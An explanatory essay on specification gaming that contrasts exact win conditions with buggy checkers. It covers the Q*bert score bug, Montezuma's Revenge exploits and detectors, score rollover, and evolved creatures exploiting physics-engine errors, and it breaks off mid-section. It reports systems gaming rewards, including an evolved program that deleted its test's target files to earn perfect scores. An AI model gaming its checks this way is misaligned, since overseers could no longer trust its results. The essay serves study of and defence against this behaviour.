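# Exact win conditions and buggy simulators: when a cheap checker can be trusted

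## What is an exact win condition, and what does it leave to the software?

In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) reported that an agent they had trained on the Atari game Q*bert earned a record score of nearly a million points by triggering a bug in the game. The objective, to raise the score, was very clear and the agent met it, but the software that kept the score was faulty.

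Engineers often use a computer to find a solution by trial and error, such as a game strategy, a walking robot or a repaired program, and they need an automatic way to tell good attempts from bad ones. A *win condition* is the formal rule that determines whether an attempt has achieved its task, or how well. It can be a pass-or-fail test, such as checkmate, or a score to maximise, such as distance travelled in ten simulated seconds. The *checker* is the software that applies the win condition to an attempt, including any game engine or simulator it depends on. The *intended semantics* are what the designers meant a pass or a high score to show, for instance that the agent plays the game well.

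*Search* is any process that tries many candidates and keeps those that score best. Chrabaszcz and his colleagues at the University of Freiburg used an old and simple kind, an evolution strategy. It starts from one neural network with about 1.7 million adjustable numbers. In each round it makes 798 copies, adds random noise to the numbers in each copy, and has every copy play one game. It then sorts the copies by score, takes a weighted average of the noise in the best 50, and shifts the network by that amount. The score is the only information about the play that the calculation uses. Reinforcement learning, the main alternative, adjusts a single agent towards the actions that brought it more reward. Researchers who work on evolution usually call the win condition a *fitness function*. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes it as an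 automated criterion for selection that reflects the researcher's goal.

An *outcome-only reward* depends only on the result, not on how the agent reached it. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) discusses a case that shows the appeal. An agent steering a boat in the racing game Coast Runners got extra reward for hitting green blocks along the track, and it ended up circling and hitting the same blocks repeatedly. Rewarding only a fast finish removes that incentive, but it also makes the reward depend entirely on the code that determines whether the race is finished.

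### Hard to solve, easy to check

Many tasks are much harder to do than to check, which is why people want fast checkers. Wei's *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law* gives Sudoku as one of its first examples. The player completes a nine-by-nine grid, in which some cells already hold clues, so that every row, column and three-by-three box contains each digit from 1 to 9 exactly once. A computer can check a finished grid almost instantly by going through the 27 rows, columns and boxes and confirming that the original clues are unchanged.

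Finding the grid can take very long if the method is crude. Zoltán Toroczkai of the University of Notre Dame estimated for the mathematics magazine Plus that brute-force search on Sequoia, then the best supercomputer available, would need about 27 hours for an easy puzzle and about 3 × 10¹⁹ years for a hard one, far longer than the age of the universe. (He and a colleague also have a much quicker method.)

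The *generation-verification gap* is the difference in effort between finding a solution and checking one. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out that anyone with a checker can also find solutions, by proposing candidates and testing each one until something passes. The gap is then the work that this search takes. Whether a cleverer method can in general avoid that work is the open P versus NP question, which asks, roughly, whether a computer can quickly solve every problem in NP, the class of problems whose answers it can quickly check. Theory has not proved that Sudoku is hard. As a letter in American Scientist (2006) pointed out, NP includes many easy problems, and nobody yet knows for certain how hard its hard ones are.

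The gap between generating an answer and verifying it also varies from task to task. *The Future of Facts* (2026), a study of this gap in language models, even cites cases in which models appear to generate better than they can verify. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) notes that generation gets easier as the share of correct answers among all possible answers grows; writing down an odd number is no harder than recognising one. By the same reasoning, a checker bug that lets wrong answers through makes passing easier, because it enlarges the set of answers that pass.

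### What designers want, what they write, and what runs

Sudoku is simple enough to show the difference between the goal, the rule and the code. The designers want a solver that has worked out the puzzle. They write down a rule about rows, columns, boxes and clues, and then somebody writes code to apply it.

The rule can be exact while the code that checks it is wrong. Suppose a programmer notices that the digits from 1 to 9 add up to 45, and writes a Sudoku checker that compares the grid with the clues and tests whether each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes sums to 45. It accepts every correct solution, but also a great many wrong grids. For example, one can start with a correct grid and choose four cells, none of them a clue, that form the corners of a rectangle inside a single box. Adding one to two diagonally opposite corners and subtracting one from the other two, while keeping every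 digit between 1 and 9, leaves all the sums at 45. The checker accepts the new grid even though some digit now appears twice in a row, column or box.

Let M be the candidates that the designers meant to accept, R those that satisfy the written rule, and C those that the code accepts or scores highly. A *false accept* is in C but not in M, and a *false reject* is in M but not in C. The checker that tests for a sum of 45 has plenty of false accepts but no false rejects, so a programmer who tried it only on correct solutions would never notice the fault. If a badly made puzzle has two valid solutions, a checker that compares each answer with one stored solution will falsely reject the other.

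A false accept can come from the rule or from the code. If a candidate is in both R and C but not in M, the code has applied the rule correctly and the rule is at fault. If it is in C but in neither R nor M, the code is at fault. An *implementation bug* is a place where the code departs from the rule or the physics it was written to implement, and an *exploit* is a behaviour that scores well only because of such a bug. The same distinctions hold when the checker gives a score instead of a pass or fail, although the boundaries of the sets are then less sharp.

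*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) defines a verifier as an oracle with three properties: its acceptances track the truth, it takes far fewer resources than generating a candidate, and a generator trained against it cannot systematically get rewarded for false claims. The paper counts game rules, program execution, and proof kernels (the programs that check formal proofs) among the few domains that have such an oracle today. This seems right for the rules of a game themselves, but the software that enforces them can have bugs, and the Freiburg agent earned its million points by exploiting one.

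All these failures are usually called *specification gaming*, which Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind define as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". They include simulator bugs, because the designer held wrong assumptions about the simulator, and they count the training environment as part of the task specification, along with the reward. An exploit of a buggy environment therefore satisfies the specification in their sense. It does not if the specification is only the written rule, since a Sudoku grid with a repeated digit breaks that rule even if the software accepts it.

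Rudner and Toner (2021) also use three levels in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a brief for policymakers, but define them differently. The ideal specification is what the designer wants, the design specification is the proxy objective that the designer builds in, and the revealed specification is what the system then does. Code has no level of its own in this scheme, so a bug appears only through the behaviour it causes. Giving code a separate level is useful in practice because it distinguishes bugs, which a programmer can fix without changing the rule, from flaws in the rule itself, which debugging can't fix.

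Researchers disagree somewhat about how much the bugs matter outside the laboratory. Rudner and Toner leave them mostly to engineers, since a robot that exploits its simulator is usually caught well before anyone deploys it. Krakovna and colleagues attribute the problem to the designer's unexamined assumptions, which remain even without a simulator. For example, a system that manages real traffic could run into bugs in the routing software that its designers never considered.

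### The layers of a checker

In the documented cases, the checker is usually a stack of programs written by different people, rather than the short yes-or-no function the word suggests. Some of these programs are decades old, and an error in any of them can change the verdict.

- The game program holds the rules of play and the score counter. For an Atari game this is the code of the original cartridge, whose authors wrote it for human players and had no reason to think of it as a measuring instrument.
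- The emulator imitates the old console's hardware on a modern computer. A game without bugs can still misbehave if the imitation departs from the original chips.
- The routine that reads the score turns the game's counter into a reward, typically by taking the change since the last reading. It has to cope with *rollover*, which happens when a stored number passes its largest value and starts again from zero or from a wrong value. The counter in Q*bert stops at 99,999, so a routine that merely subtracts would record a loss of nearly 100,000 points at the moment the agent gains a few.
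- The physics engine, in a simulator, computes motion in *time steps*, the slices of simulated time that it advances in one calculation. It works out the forces, moves every object a little, and repeats. Mistakes in the arithmetic or in the collision code can come out as speed that no motor or muscle supplied.
- The training harness connects the learner to everything else. It starts and stops each attempt, passes in the images and collects the scores.

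It can be hard to tell from outside which layer is at fault. Chrabaszcz and colleagues called the fault they found an in-game bug, but said they did not know why the game behaved as it did.

Harness settings affect what the win condition amounts to, even when the game itself is unchanged. The Freiburg harness had the agent choose an action on every fourth frame, except in Space Invaders, where it used every third so that the laser would be visible. It ended each attempt after 25,000 steps. It also left out reward clipping, a common practice of limiting every reward to a small fixed range. Chrabaszcz and colleagues observed that without clipping, their agents put more weight on the most valuable events, sometimes neglecting the main objective of the game.

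A harness can also fail outright. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment in automatic program repair that used evolution to alter faulty programs. The fitness function rewarded output close to a target stored in text files. After several generations, many programs that plainly did not work received perfect scores at once. One candidate had deleted the target files when it ran, and the test function, with nothing left to compare, gave it and all its peers perfect scores. Lehman and colleagues file the case under "misspecified fitness functions", but it fits better among the bugs, because the rule (match the target) was reasonable and the code kept awarding points after the target was deleted.

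### Bad rules and simplified physics

Karl Sims's virtual creatures show that a scoring rule can be bad even when the simulator works correctly. In 1994 Sims evolved bodies made of jointed blocks, driven by small neural networks, in a simulated world with gravity and friction. As Lehman and colleagues recount, he at first scored land creatures by their average ground velocity over a lifetime of ten simulated seconds, hoping they would evolve limbs or snake-like movement. Instead, they evolved tall, rigid bodies and gained speed by falling over. Some also somersaulted, which kept them moving fast for longer.

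A real tower would also pick up speed as it toppled, because its height gives it potential energy that turns into motion, so the simulation was correct on that point. The rule was wrong because it rewarded energy the creature had before it did anything. Sims therefore left the physics alone and gave each creature time to settle at the start of the simulation before rewarding motion.

Repairing a rule can take more than one attempt. Peter Krcah, who built on Sims's work, bred creatures to jump, and first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some grew into towers and stood still. He then measured how far from the ground the initially lowest block got. This produced a creature with a heavy head on a long thin pole, which kicked off, fell head first and swung its foot into the air. It scored almost ten times better than before without jumping. Both rules were exact,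 and neither result came from a fault in the physics. Exact rules can also fail where no physics is involved. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs tested GenProg, an evolutionary program-repair system, on a faulty sorting program, and checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg's solution passed by always returning an empty list, which contains nothing out of order.

A simulator can also depart from nature on purpose. Sims simulated water for his swimming creatures by turning off gravity and adding resistance to moving surfaces, while the fluid itself never moved. This was a deliberate simplification, not a bug. Whether a creature that swims well in such water is a false accept depends on what the designer wanted. The creature is a success if it is meant for an animated film, but it may well be a failure if someone plans to build it and put it in a pond.

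It can be hard to tell a simplification from a bug, and the people involved may disagree. William Punch worked with physicists who wanted to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. They supplied a well-vetted model of the forces between atoms as the fitness function, and the search returned an arrangement with all the atoms at a single point. The physicists asked why the algorithm had violated the laws of physics, and Punch's side asked why the physics model allowed that arrangement. The model had a bug if it was meant to cover any arrangement, but if it was meant only for atoms at ordinary distances, the search had pushed a sound simplification past its range. The physicists patched the model, got another impossible result, and ended the collaboration.

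The same doubt applies to a soft-robot simulator. A deliberate shortcut, meant to save computing, gave creatures with few cells a longer time step. Evolution then reduced bodies to a few cells, which gained free energy from the coarser calculation. There too the researchers changed the simulator once they saw the result, which suggests they had never meant the shortcut to supply energy.

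## How have agents turned game bugs into record scores?

The Freiburg agent scored close to a million points in Q*bert but completed only one level. The player in Q*bert hops between the platforms of a pyramid, changes the colour of each one by landing on it, and moves on to the next level once all of them have changed. A high score should mean that the player completed many levels.

Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained the agent on 400 processors for ten hours. One processor only tested the current network, and the other 399 each tried out two altered copies in every iteration of the search, for a total of 798 copies per iteration. They ran the training three times for each game, and the agent found the bug in one of the three Q*bert runs.

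The evolution strategy uses the scores only to put the copies in order. Call the network's adjustable numbers θ, and the noise in the fifty best copies ε₁ to ε₅₀, best first. The next network is then

θ + σ(w₁ε₁ + w₂ε₂ + … + w₅₀ε₅₀),

where σ is a fixed step size and the weight wᵢ is proportional to log 50.5 − log i. The weights add up to one, which gives the best copy about 8% of the total, the tenth about 3% and the fiftieth almost nothing. A copy that scores a million gets the same 8% as a copy that comes first by ten points, so a single lucky game would probably not have carried the network over to the bug. Presumably several copies triggered it in the same iteration, and others kept doing so in later ones.

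### Eight games out of thirty

After training, the researchers tested each final network in 30 games without changing it between games. Each game began with a random number of idle moves, up to 30, to vary the starting situation slightly.

When the trick works, the agent first completes level 1 normally, then starts jumping from platform to platform, apparently at random. The game fails to advance to the second level. The platforms start to blink, and the agent gains points rapidly until the time limit ends the game. The trick failed in 22 of the 30 games, and the agent got a low score in those.

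The published result for this network is 263,242 ± 433,050, which gives the mean over the 30 games and their spread. These two numbers and the split of 22 to 8 are enough to work out roughly what the games looked like. Suppose that eight games scored H points each and the other 22 scored L. Then

(8H + 22L) / 30 = 263,242,

and the standard deviation is (H − L) × √(8/30 × 22/30), or about 0.442 × (H − L). Setting this equal to 433,050 gives a gap of about 979,000 points, so H is about 981,000 and L about 2,000. If the researchers used the slightly different formula for the standard deviation of a sample, H comes out at about 969,000 and L at about 6,500. The real scores will have varied within each group, but either way eight games supplied at least 98% of all the points.

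So the mean of 263,242 is roughly the share of games in which the network can set off the fault, multiplied by the points the fault gives. It poorly predicts the score of any single game. The next best of the three Q*bert networks averaged 16,673 points with a spread of only 6, so it scored almost the same every time. The network that uses the bug has a mean about sixteen times higher, but it scored lower in most games.

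*First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2021) gives 26,172 points as the best average that a published learning algorithm had reached on Q*bert, and 13,455 as the average human score. By that standard, the second network played respectably, and the first network's low-scoring games were poor.

Chrabaszcz and colleagues left the score in their results table and described the bug in the text, without correcting either. This is fair to careful readers but of little help to someone who copies the table. A median or a count of completed levels would have shown the difference at once. The fault is probably in the game program.

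### Dying on purpose

The same experiments produced another Q*bert trick, which seems to need no bug. The agent collects some points and then stops trying to complete the level. It waits until an enemy is right next to it and jumps off the edge of the pyramid. The enemy follows and dies, and the agent keeps repeating the manoeuvre.

Retellings differ on whether the agent loses a life when it jumps. Chrabaszcz and colleagues, who had the recordings, write that it does, and that killing the enemy earns enough points for an extra life. Accounts in which the agent loses nothing may be based on the number of lives at the end of the cycle, which is the same as at the start.

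The trick works only because the researchers set up the training harness to continue each attempt after the first death, so that agents could learn strategies that span several lives. If they had stopped at the first death, as some other teams do, the jump would have ended the game.

The rest of the cycle seems to be the game working as programmed. An enemy chases the player, killing it earns a bonus, and enough points earn an extra life. If the experiment's designers wanted an agent that completes levels, this is a false accept, but the fault is in the rule that equates points with progress. The agent that played Alien behaved similarly. It picked up an item that made it invincible, went to where enemies appear and killed them for points, though it could not tell when the invincibility ran out. Debugging would not have changed either behaviour, but it might have removed the entire million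 points in the case of the blinking platforms.

### How a five-digit score can reach a million

A Q*bert score near a million is puzzling because the game's display rolls over after 99,999. Software that only subtracted each five-digit reading from the next could not have recorded it.

One explanation is that the software detects each rollover and adds back the missing 100,000. Another is that the console's memory holds a sixth digit that the screen does not show. Chrabaszcz and colleagues do not say which is right, but a later result favours the sixth digit. In 2021 Ecoffet and colleagues reported that their search averaged 999,975 points on Q*bert over five runs. Both teams used the Atari games in OpenAI Gym, a public collection of test environments. Correcting for every rollover would not cap the score near a million, but a six-digit counter cannot go above 999,999.

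This is an inference from the scores, and it doesn't settle whether the later search used the same bug. But it suggests that the Freiburg agent was lucky with its time limit. Chrabaszcz and colleagues describe its score of nearly a million as what the agent could collect in the time allowed. In a somewhat longer game, the counter might have rolled over and erased the record.

### The treasure room curse

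In Montezuma's Revenge, an explorer moves through the rooms of a temple, collecting keys and opening doors. The last room of each level is a treasure room full of gems worth 1,000 points each, and after a while the game moves the player on to the next level. The score should reflect how far the player has got through the temple.

Reinforcement learning agents have long done poorly at this game because they may need hundreds of precise actions between one reward and the next. *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) addresses this with a search that keeps an archive of the places it has reached. The search shrinks every screen image to 11 by 8 pixels with a few shades of grey, and treats images that then look the same as one "cell". For each cell, it stores the best known route and a saved state of the emulator. It then picks a cell, restores the saved state, takes up to 100 random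 actions, and adds any new cells to the archive. If it reaches a known cell with a higher score, or with the same score in fewer steps, the new route replaces the old one. This phase uses no neural network. The researchers train one afterwards, using the best routes as demonstrations.

Of 100 search runs, 57 solved level 1. In 51 of those, the highest-scoring route used a bug called the "treasure room curse". After a certain sequence of actions, the game no longer moves the player on, and gems keep appearing for as long as he stays. Human players already knew about the bug, and Ecoffet and colleagues cite a list of Atari curiosities that includes it.

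The archive makes the search more likely to keep exploiting this bug. An agent that stays in one room keeps producing similar screens, which tend to fall into cells already in the archive. Each extra gem adds a thousand points to the route to such a cell, so the search stores the new route. It also resets two of the counters that make a much-used cell less likely to be chosen, on the reasonable assumption that a better route makes the cell worth exploring again. This rule is meant to reward progress, but here it sends the search back to the treasure room.

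Ecoffet and colleagues found the highest level that any route in the archive had reached and discarded every route that ended on a lower level. An agent under the curse cannot leave the treasure room, so a route that reaches level 2 can't have triggered the curse on level 1. The filter takes little computation and works without recognising the bug or knowing the exact actions that trigger it.

This workaround is also cruder than a real repair. It discards legitimate routes that scored well on level 1 and happened to end there, which matters little when the aim is only to find one good demonstration per run. More seriously, it can still accept a route that reaches the highest level and triggers the curse there. That risk was probably small in these experiments, since only one of the 100 runs solved level 2.

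Networks trained with the filtered routes as demonstrations averaged 43,763 points, above the human expert average of 34,900 that Ecoffet and colleagues cite. The unfiltered search had averaged 57,439. The search and network scores are not directly comparable, because the search ran in a game without randomness and the networks played with some. But the networks' lower score is clearly the better measure of how well the method gets through the temple.

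Another version of the search needed no filter. It replaced the shrunken images with facts about the game, such as the player's position, room, level and keys, and it preferred to continue from cells on the highest level reached so far. In the 2021 paper, a cell one level behind gets a tenth of the weight. The bug still gave as many points as before, but the search spent less time where it could occur, and none of the highest-scoring routes used it. This version solved about nine levels per run, and by then advancing through the levels earned more points than staying in a room full of gems.

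The curse is a fault in the original game program. Montezuma's Revenge is also affected by a bug in the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), the standard software for running Atari games in research. This bug can block progress once an agent is on its last life. In 2021 Ecoffet and colleagues worked around it by ending every attempt at the first death, so the agent never reached its last life but also couldn't use its spare ones. They needed this only for the version of Go-Explore that plays its way back to earlier situations instead of restoring them.

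### A loop in the middle room

Two researchers at Google, Mhammedi and Cohan (2026), found another bug in the same game, one they describe as previously undocumented. In *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, they were testing a search called Go-With-Uncertainty, which moves a population of explorers, called particles, through the game in parallel. Each particle takes a few random actions at a time. The method then picks a winner, the surviving particle with the most reward so far, breaking ties by choosing the one in the least familiar situation. Particles that have died restart from a copy of the winner's state, and at regular intervals all the others in the group do too.

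This makes the search quick, but it also spreads the effects of a bug. A particle that collects a single undeserved reward becomes the winner of its group, and the whole group soon continues from that particle's position. If the other groups all have less reward, they restart from the same position too.

The bug occurs in the middle room of each level, which contains a torch and a rolling skull. If the agent is carrying a key when it jumps left from the rope on the right-hand side and touches the skull's platform, the game takes the key and gives a reward. The key in the game's first room reappears after a while, so the agent can fetch it and repeat the jump indefinitely, collecting more reward without ever leaving the level.

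Mhammedi and Cohan wrote a small detector for this, which runs whenever a particle receives a positive reward. It works from the screen image alone, in two steps:

- It cuts a square of 20 by 20 pixels out of the image, at a spot that identifies the middle room, and compares it with stored samples of that room from different levels. If the pixel-by-pixel distance is small enough, the agent is in the middle room.
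- It then looks at the last four frames in the area around the rope, and takes the largest change in any pixel from one frame to the next. A big change indicates a sudden burst of movement, as when the agent jumps off the rope.

If both tests are positive, the detector marks the particle as dead. The particle can then no longer be the winner, and the search replaces it with a copy of one that can. The researchers did not have to change the game program, which would have required finding the faulty instruction in an old cartridge.

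The detector is itself a fairly rough checker. It would also kill a particle that earned a legitimate reward in the middle room within a few frames of jumping off the rope. The search can tolerate some such errors because it has many other particles. Missing an exploit would be worse, since a single one could take over the population.

The detector's effect on the final agents is less certain. Mhammedi and Cohan list it among the aids for the exploration phase, and say they trained the final networks on the game's original rewards alone. Those networks start from demonstrations without the exploit, but the game would still reward them for using the exploit if they came across it. They averaged 196,312 points, compared with 98,249 for the routes the search had found.

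The researchers give a different reason for the highest scores. Some of the best networks finish some levels faster by walking back and forth between the first room and the one next to it until the key reappears, instead of fetching keys from distant rooms. The researchers consider the reappearing key a feature, because certain levels cannot be finished without using the first room's key several times. That seems right, but the distinction is narrow, because the same key allows both the legitimate shortcut and the endless loop, and only the reward at the skull's platform is a fault. Counting how often the final agents touch that platform while holding a key would show whether the shortcut alone explains the scores.

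### When passing a million looked like a disaster

In the examples so far, the software gave agents points they hadn't earned. It can also take away points an agent has earned, and for a long time several Atari games did this when the score reached one million.

The cause is again rollover. The score resets after 999,999, so a routine that only subtracts the old score from the new one records a change of about minus one million. The ALE reported this change as the agent's reward in Asterix, Video Pinball and Defender. An agent that had earned 1,200,000 points would have a recorded total of about 200,000, which is lower than that of an agent that had earned 300,000. Under the intended meaning of the score, this is a false reject that affects only the strongest players.

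The effect on learning depends on whether the researchers clip rewards. If they do, the loss of a million points shrinks to an ordinary small penalty, so training is almost undisturbed and the main damage is to the reported score. Without clipping, the agent receives by far the largest penalty in the game when it is playing best, and it may well learn to avoid getting that far.

In the results that Ecoffet and colleagues published in 2021, the exploration phase of Go-Explore averaged between 996,000 and one million points in at least eight games, including 999,500 in Asterix, 999,900 in Road Runner, 999,990 in Frostbite and 999,999 in Video Pinball. These scores probably cluster because of a ceiling at one million, since eight different games are unlikely to run out of points at the same place. The researchers recorded the highest final score from any game, and a route that passed a million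 would lose nearly all its points, so the best surviving routes finish just below that mark. In Video Pinball, the search appears to have found games that end one point short of it.

A score of 999,990 in Frostbite, where the average human gets 4,335, is a triumph, and nobody looking at these numbers would suspect a fault straight away. But the score is capped, so the table can't show how much higher the same method might have gone. The cap is also hard to notice on video because the agent is playing normally, whereas an undeserved million at least looks odd, with platforms blinking and the agent hopping about to no purpose.

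The fault in Montezuma's Revenge may have survived because ordinary agents scored too low to trigger it. A 2019 scan of the Atari games for large negative rewards did not list it, but such a scan can only find faults at scores that some agent reaches. Apart from Go-Explore, the best published average on the game under the usual test conditions was 11,618 points, far below the score at which the counter goes wrong.

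The human world record in Montezuma's Revenge was 1,219,200 points, above the ceiling on scores in the ALE, so an agent that beat the record would have appeared to fall well short of it. Ecoffet and colleagues therefore patched the ALE before comparing their agent, Go-Explore, with the record. With the patch, the version of Go-Explore that used facts about the game averaged 1,731,645 points in games limited to 400,000 frames, or just under two hours of play. In 2019 they had already reported a single run of 18,003,200 points, in which an agent played for 28.7 hours without the time limit and solved 1,441 levels, so they must have had some way past the ceiling for that run. The later figure is stronger evidence because it is an average under the standard limit.

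The fault here is in the routine that reads the score. The game itself works as its designers intended, since a human player who rolls the counter over knows he hasn't lost a million points. Reading a game's memory from outside can go wrong in other ways too. For the first version of Go-Explore, Ecoffet and colleagues considered taking the player's room and position directly from memory. But when the player enters a new room, the game shows a black screen for a few frames and updates the two values at different moments, so they briefly contradict each other. The researchers took the information from the screen instead.

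### Winning because the opponent crashes

In the Atari cases, the checker is a game program with some software around it. In a contest between programs, the result also depends on the opponents, so their bugs can affect it too.

Lehman and colleagues recount a case from 1997, when students on an artificial intelligence course at the University of Texas at Austin wrote programs to play each other at five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on a board with no edges. Most of the programs looked ahead through possible moves, but one was an evolved neural network that gave its moves as coordinates, which could be extremely large. It evolved to open with a move very far away, and this won many games. Opposing programs ran out of memory when they expanded their representation of the board to include the distant square, and they forfeited the match when they crashed.

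This could easily happen. If a program stores every square between the stones, a move a million squares away along both axes needs a grid of a million by a million squares. At one byte per square, that is a terabyte, far more than any student's computer had in 1997.

A win in this contest should have meant that one program played better than the other, and it is not obvious what was at fault when it didn't. The bug was in the opponents, which were supposed to handle any move on an unlimited board and could not. The distant move was arguably legal, and the software that ran the matches correctly applied the rule that a crashed program loses, which is sensible because a contest has to end somehow. If the opponents count as part of the checker, the evolved player used an exploit in the ordinary sense, but if they count only as competitors, it fully satisfied a written rule that was a bad measure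 of playing strength.

The choice of repair depends on the answer. The organisers could limit the board or ban moves too far from the other stones, but then the students would be playing a different game. Treating a crash as no result would remove the reward for causing one, but a losing program could then avoid defeat by crashing. The least intrusive repair is to have the opponents' programs store only the occupied squares. A distant stone then needs almost no memory, so the opponent no longer crashes on the opening move, and the evolved player has wasted a turn.

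## How have physics simulators rewarded impossible motion?

A bug in a physics simulator can give a robot speed, height or energy, much as a bug in a game can give a player points or a win it didn't earn. If the win condition measures how far the robot travels or how high it jumps, the bug directly raises the robot's score.

In each time step, a physics engine starts from the stored position and speed of every object. A typical step has four parts:

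1. The engine adds up the forces on each object, such as gravity, friction, drag and the pull of muscles or motors.
2. It uses the forces to update the speeds, and the speeds to update the positions. This is *numerical integration*.
3. It looks for objects that now overlap, which is *collision detection*.
4. It pushes overlapping objects apart, which is *collision response*.

Simulated objects routinely overlap. A foot moving at 3 metres a second advances 3 centimetres in a 0.01-second step, so it seldom stops exactly at the floor. It may be above the floor at the end of one step and a centimetre or two inside it at the end of the next. Some engines then treat the floor as a stiff spring that pushes harder the deeper the foot has sunk. Others change the foot's speed at once, as if it had bounced. The simulator that Karl Sims published with his virtual creatures in 1994 used springs for slow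 contacts and instant speed changes for fast ones.

### Free energy from twitching

The simplest way to integrate is the *explicit Euler method*, which treats speeds and forces as constant during each step. Sims used it in his first simulator for swimming creatures. Lehman and colleagues recount that it worked well for typical motion, but its errors could build up in faster motion. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts quickly, gaining energy from these errors and moving through the water at unrealistic speeds.

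A weight on a spring shows why fast motion is the problem. Let x be the distance of the weight from its resting point, v its speed, and ω the frequency of its swing in radians per second, where one full swing back and forth is 2π radians. The spring gives the weight an acceleration of −ω²x. With a time step of h seconds, the Euler method calculates

x′ = x + hv

v′ = v − hω²x

where x′ and v′ are the values after the step. The energy of the weight, per kilogram, is E = ½(v² + ω²x²). Putting the new values into this formula gives

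E′ = ½[(v − hω²x)² + ω²(x + hv)²].

When one multiplies out the brackets, the terms −2hω²xv and +2hω²xv cancel, which leaves

E′ = E × (1 + ω²h²).

A real spring without friction would keep its energy constant, but the simulated one gains energy at every step, wherever the weight is.

With a time step of 0.01 seconds, a spring oscillating at 10 radians per second, or about one and a half swings a second, gains 1% in energy at each step. Its energy would grow about 2.7-fold in one second and about 21,000-fold over the ten seconds of one of Sims's tests. At 1 radian per second, the energy would grow by only about 1% in one second and 10% in ten. A programmer who tried out the simulator with slow paddling would have had little reason to suspect anything.

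In water, drag also removes energy. If drag slows the weight with an acceleration of −γv, the same calculation shows that the energy changes over time by a factor of about 1 − γh + ω²h² per step. The integration error therefore adds more energy than drag removes when ω is above √(γ/h). With γ at 0.5 per second and the same time step, that threshold is about 7 radians per second, or just over one swing a second. A limb that swings faster than this gains energy from the water it pushes against, when it should lose energy as slower limbs do.

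The formula is a simplified model that leaves out the muscles and small neural networks of Sims's creatures, so it does not predict how fast they swam. It does explain why evolution favoured twitching over long strokes. Evolution probably favoured small body parts because a light part can reverse direction quickly. In the published version, a muscle's strength depended on the maximum cross-section of the two parts it joined, so a small flap on a large body could have a very strong muscle for its weight.

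A shorter time step would have helped only up to a point. Over a fixed period, the energy grows by a factor of roughly e^(ω²h × time), so the exponent is proportional to the step and to the square of the frequency. A creature that twitched three times as fast would cancel out a ninefold cut in the step. Changing the method works much better. Sims's published simulator used a Runge-Kutta-Fehlberg method, which calculates the forces at several points within each step, estimates its own error and adjusts the step length to suit. The classical fourth-order Runge-Kutta method, a close relative, would lose about one part in 72 million of the faster spring's energy per step.

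Swapping the order of two lines in the program can also fix this. If the program updates the speed first and then uses the new speed to update the position, the spring's energy wobbles a little but does not keep growing, provided ωh is less than 2.

### Pushed apart too hard

Sims's jumping creatures exploited a fault in the collision code. When a creature brought the corners of two of its own body parts together in a certain way, the contact triggered an error that threw the creature into the air. Lehman and colleagues compare the result to impossibly strong grasshoppers.

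A real body cannot lift itself like this. When two of its parts collide, they push each other equally hard in opposite directions, so the collision alone cannot raise the creature's centre of gravity. To do that, the creature has to push against the ground. The faulty code must therefore have applied a push without an equal push in the opposite direction. Some of Sims's creatures also moved by hitting themselves with paddle-like limbs, because of a bug in how the simulator conserved momentum. The two faults may well have been related.

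After Sims patched the errors, evolution produced many ways of moving that did not depend on them. Many swimmers paddled or wagged a tail, and some had several segments and wound through the water like snakes. On land, some creatures pulled themselves along like inchworms, walked like lizards on the corners of their blocks, or rocked forwards by waving a limb in the air. The jumpers that evolved without the bug were simpler and less varied. Sims also included some of the failures in *Evolved Virtual Creatures* (1994), as outtakes of creatures cheating in unexpected ways.

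The published simulator also guarded against creatures whose parts overlapped from the start. Otherwise, the collision code would push the parts apart at the start of the test, giving the creature motion it hadn't produced itself. Sims ran a short simulation first to let the parts separate, and removed any creature whose parts still overlapped. He also had the program shorten any time step that produced an overlap deeper than a set tolerance.

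The simulator in which Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved the soft robots mentioned earlier also varied its time step, but based on the number of cells in a body. It gave bodies with few cells a longer step, on the assumption that they would be more stable. Tiny robots evolved as a result, and their lowest cells could sink into the ground between steps without the engine detecting a collision. The engine then pushed the cells out, and the robots vibrated and drifted quickly across the ground.

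Modelling the ground as a spring shows where the energy came from. Suppose a cell ends one step just above the ground, moving down at speed v. The ground doesn't push on it during the next step, so the cell ends that step at a depth of vh with its speed unchanged. In a real landing, the ground would have slowed the cell, and the energy in the spring would have come from the cell's own motion. Here the cell keeps its kinetic energy of ½v² per kilogram, and the engine adds ½ω²(vh)² for the compressed spring, where ω is the frequency at which the cell would bounce on it. The total grows by a factor of 1 + ω²h², the same as in the Euler calculation. A step five times as long gives the cell 25 times as much extra energy.

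Most cells are not right at the surface when a step begins, so the usual gain is smaller, and the actual simulator may have handled contact differently. But the model shows why a vibrating robot could gain enough from a longer step to make up for having a very small body.

Lehman and colleagues list three repairs:

- Cheney's team increased the damping on contact with the ground, so that a cell lost more energy when it touched down.
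- They raised the minimum size of a creature.
- They changed the calculation of the time step so that cells sank less far into the ground.

Only the new time step deals with the cause. Extra damping removes some of the energy that the simulator wrongly creates, but it presumably also takes energy from robots whose bouncing is physically realistic. A minimum size keeps evolution away from the bodies with the longest time steps, but it also excludes any small robot that would have moved well under accurate physics. Using all three may still have been sensible, since nobody could be sure that the new time step calculation would work for every body that evolution might produce.

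Sims's twitching swimmers exploited errors in his Euler method, which worked the same way for every creature. The soft-robot simulator set the length of each time step by counting the robot's cells, so a robot's body could also change how accurately it was tested. Evolution therefore selected for bodies that made the test less accurate, as well as for movement.

### A force too large to store

In 1997, Robert Feldt, a software researcher at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, came across a different kind of fault while using evolution to write control programs for a system that stops landing aircraft. The aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the program sets the drums' brake pressure.

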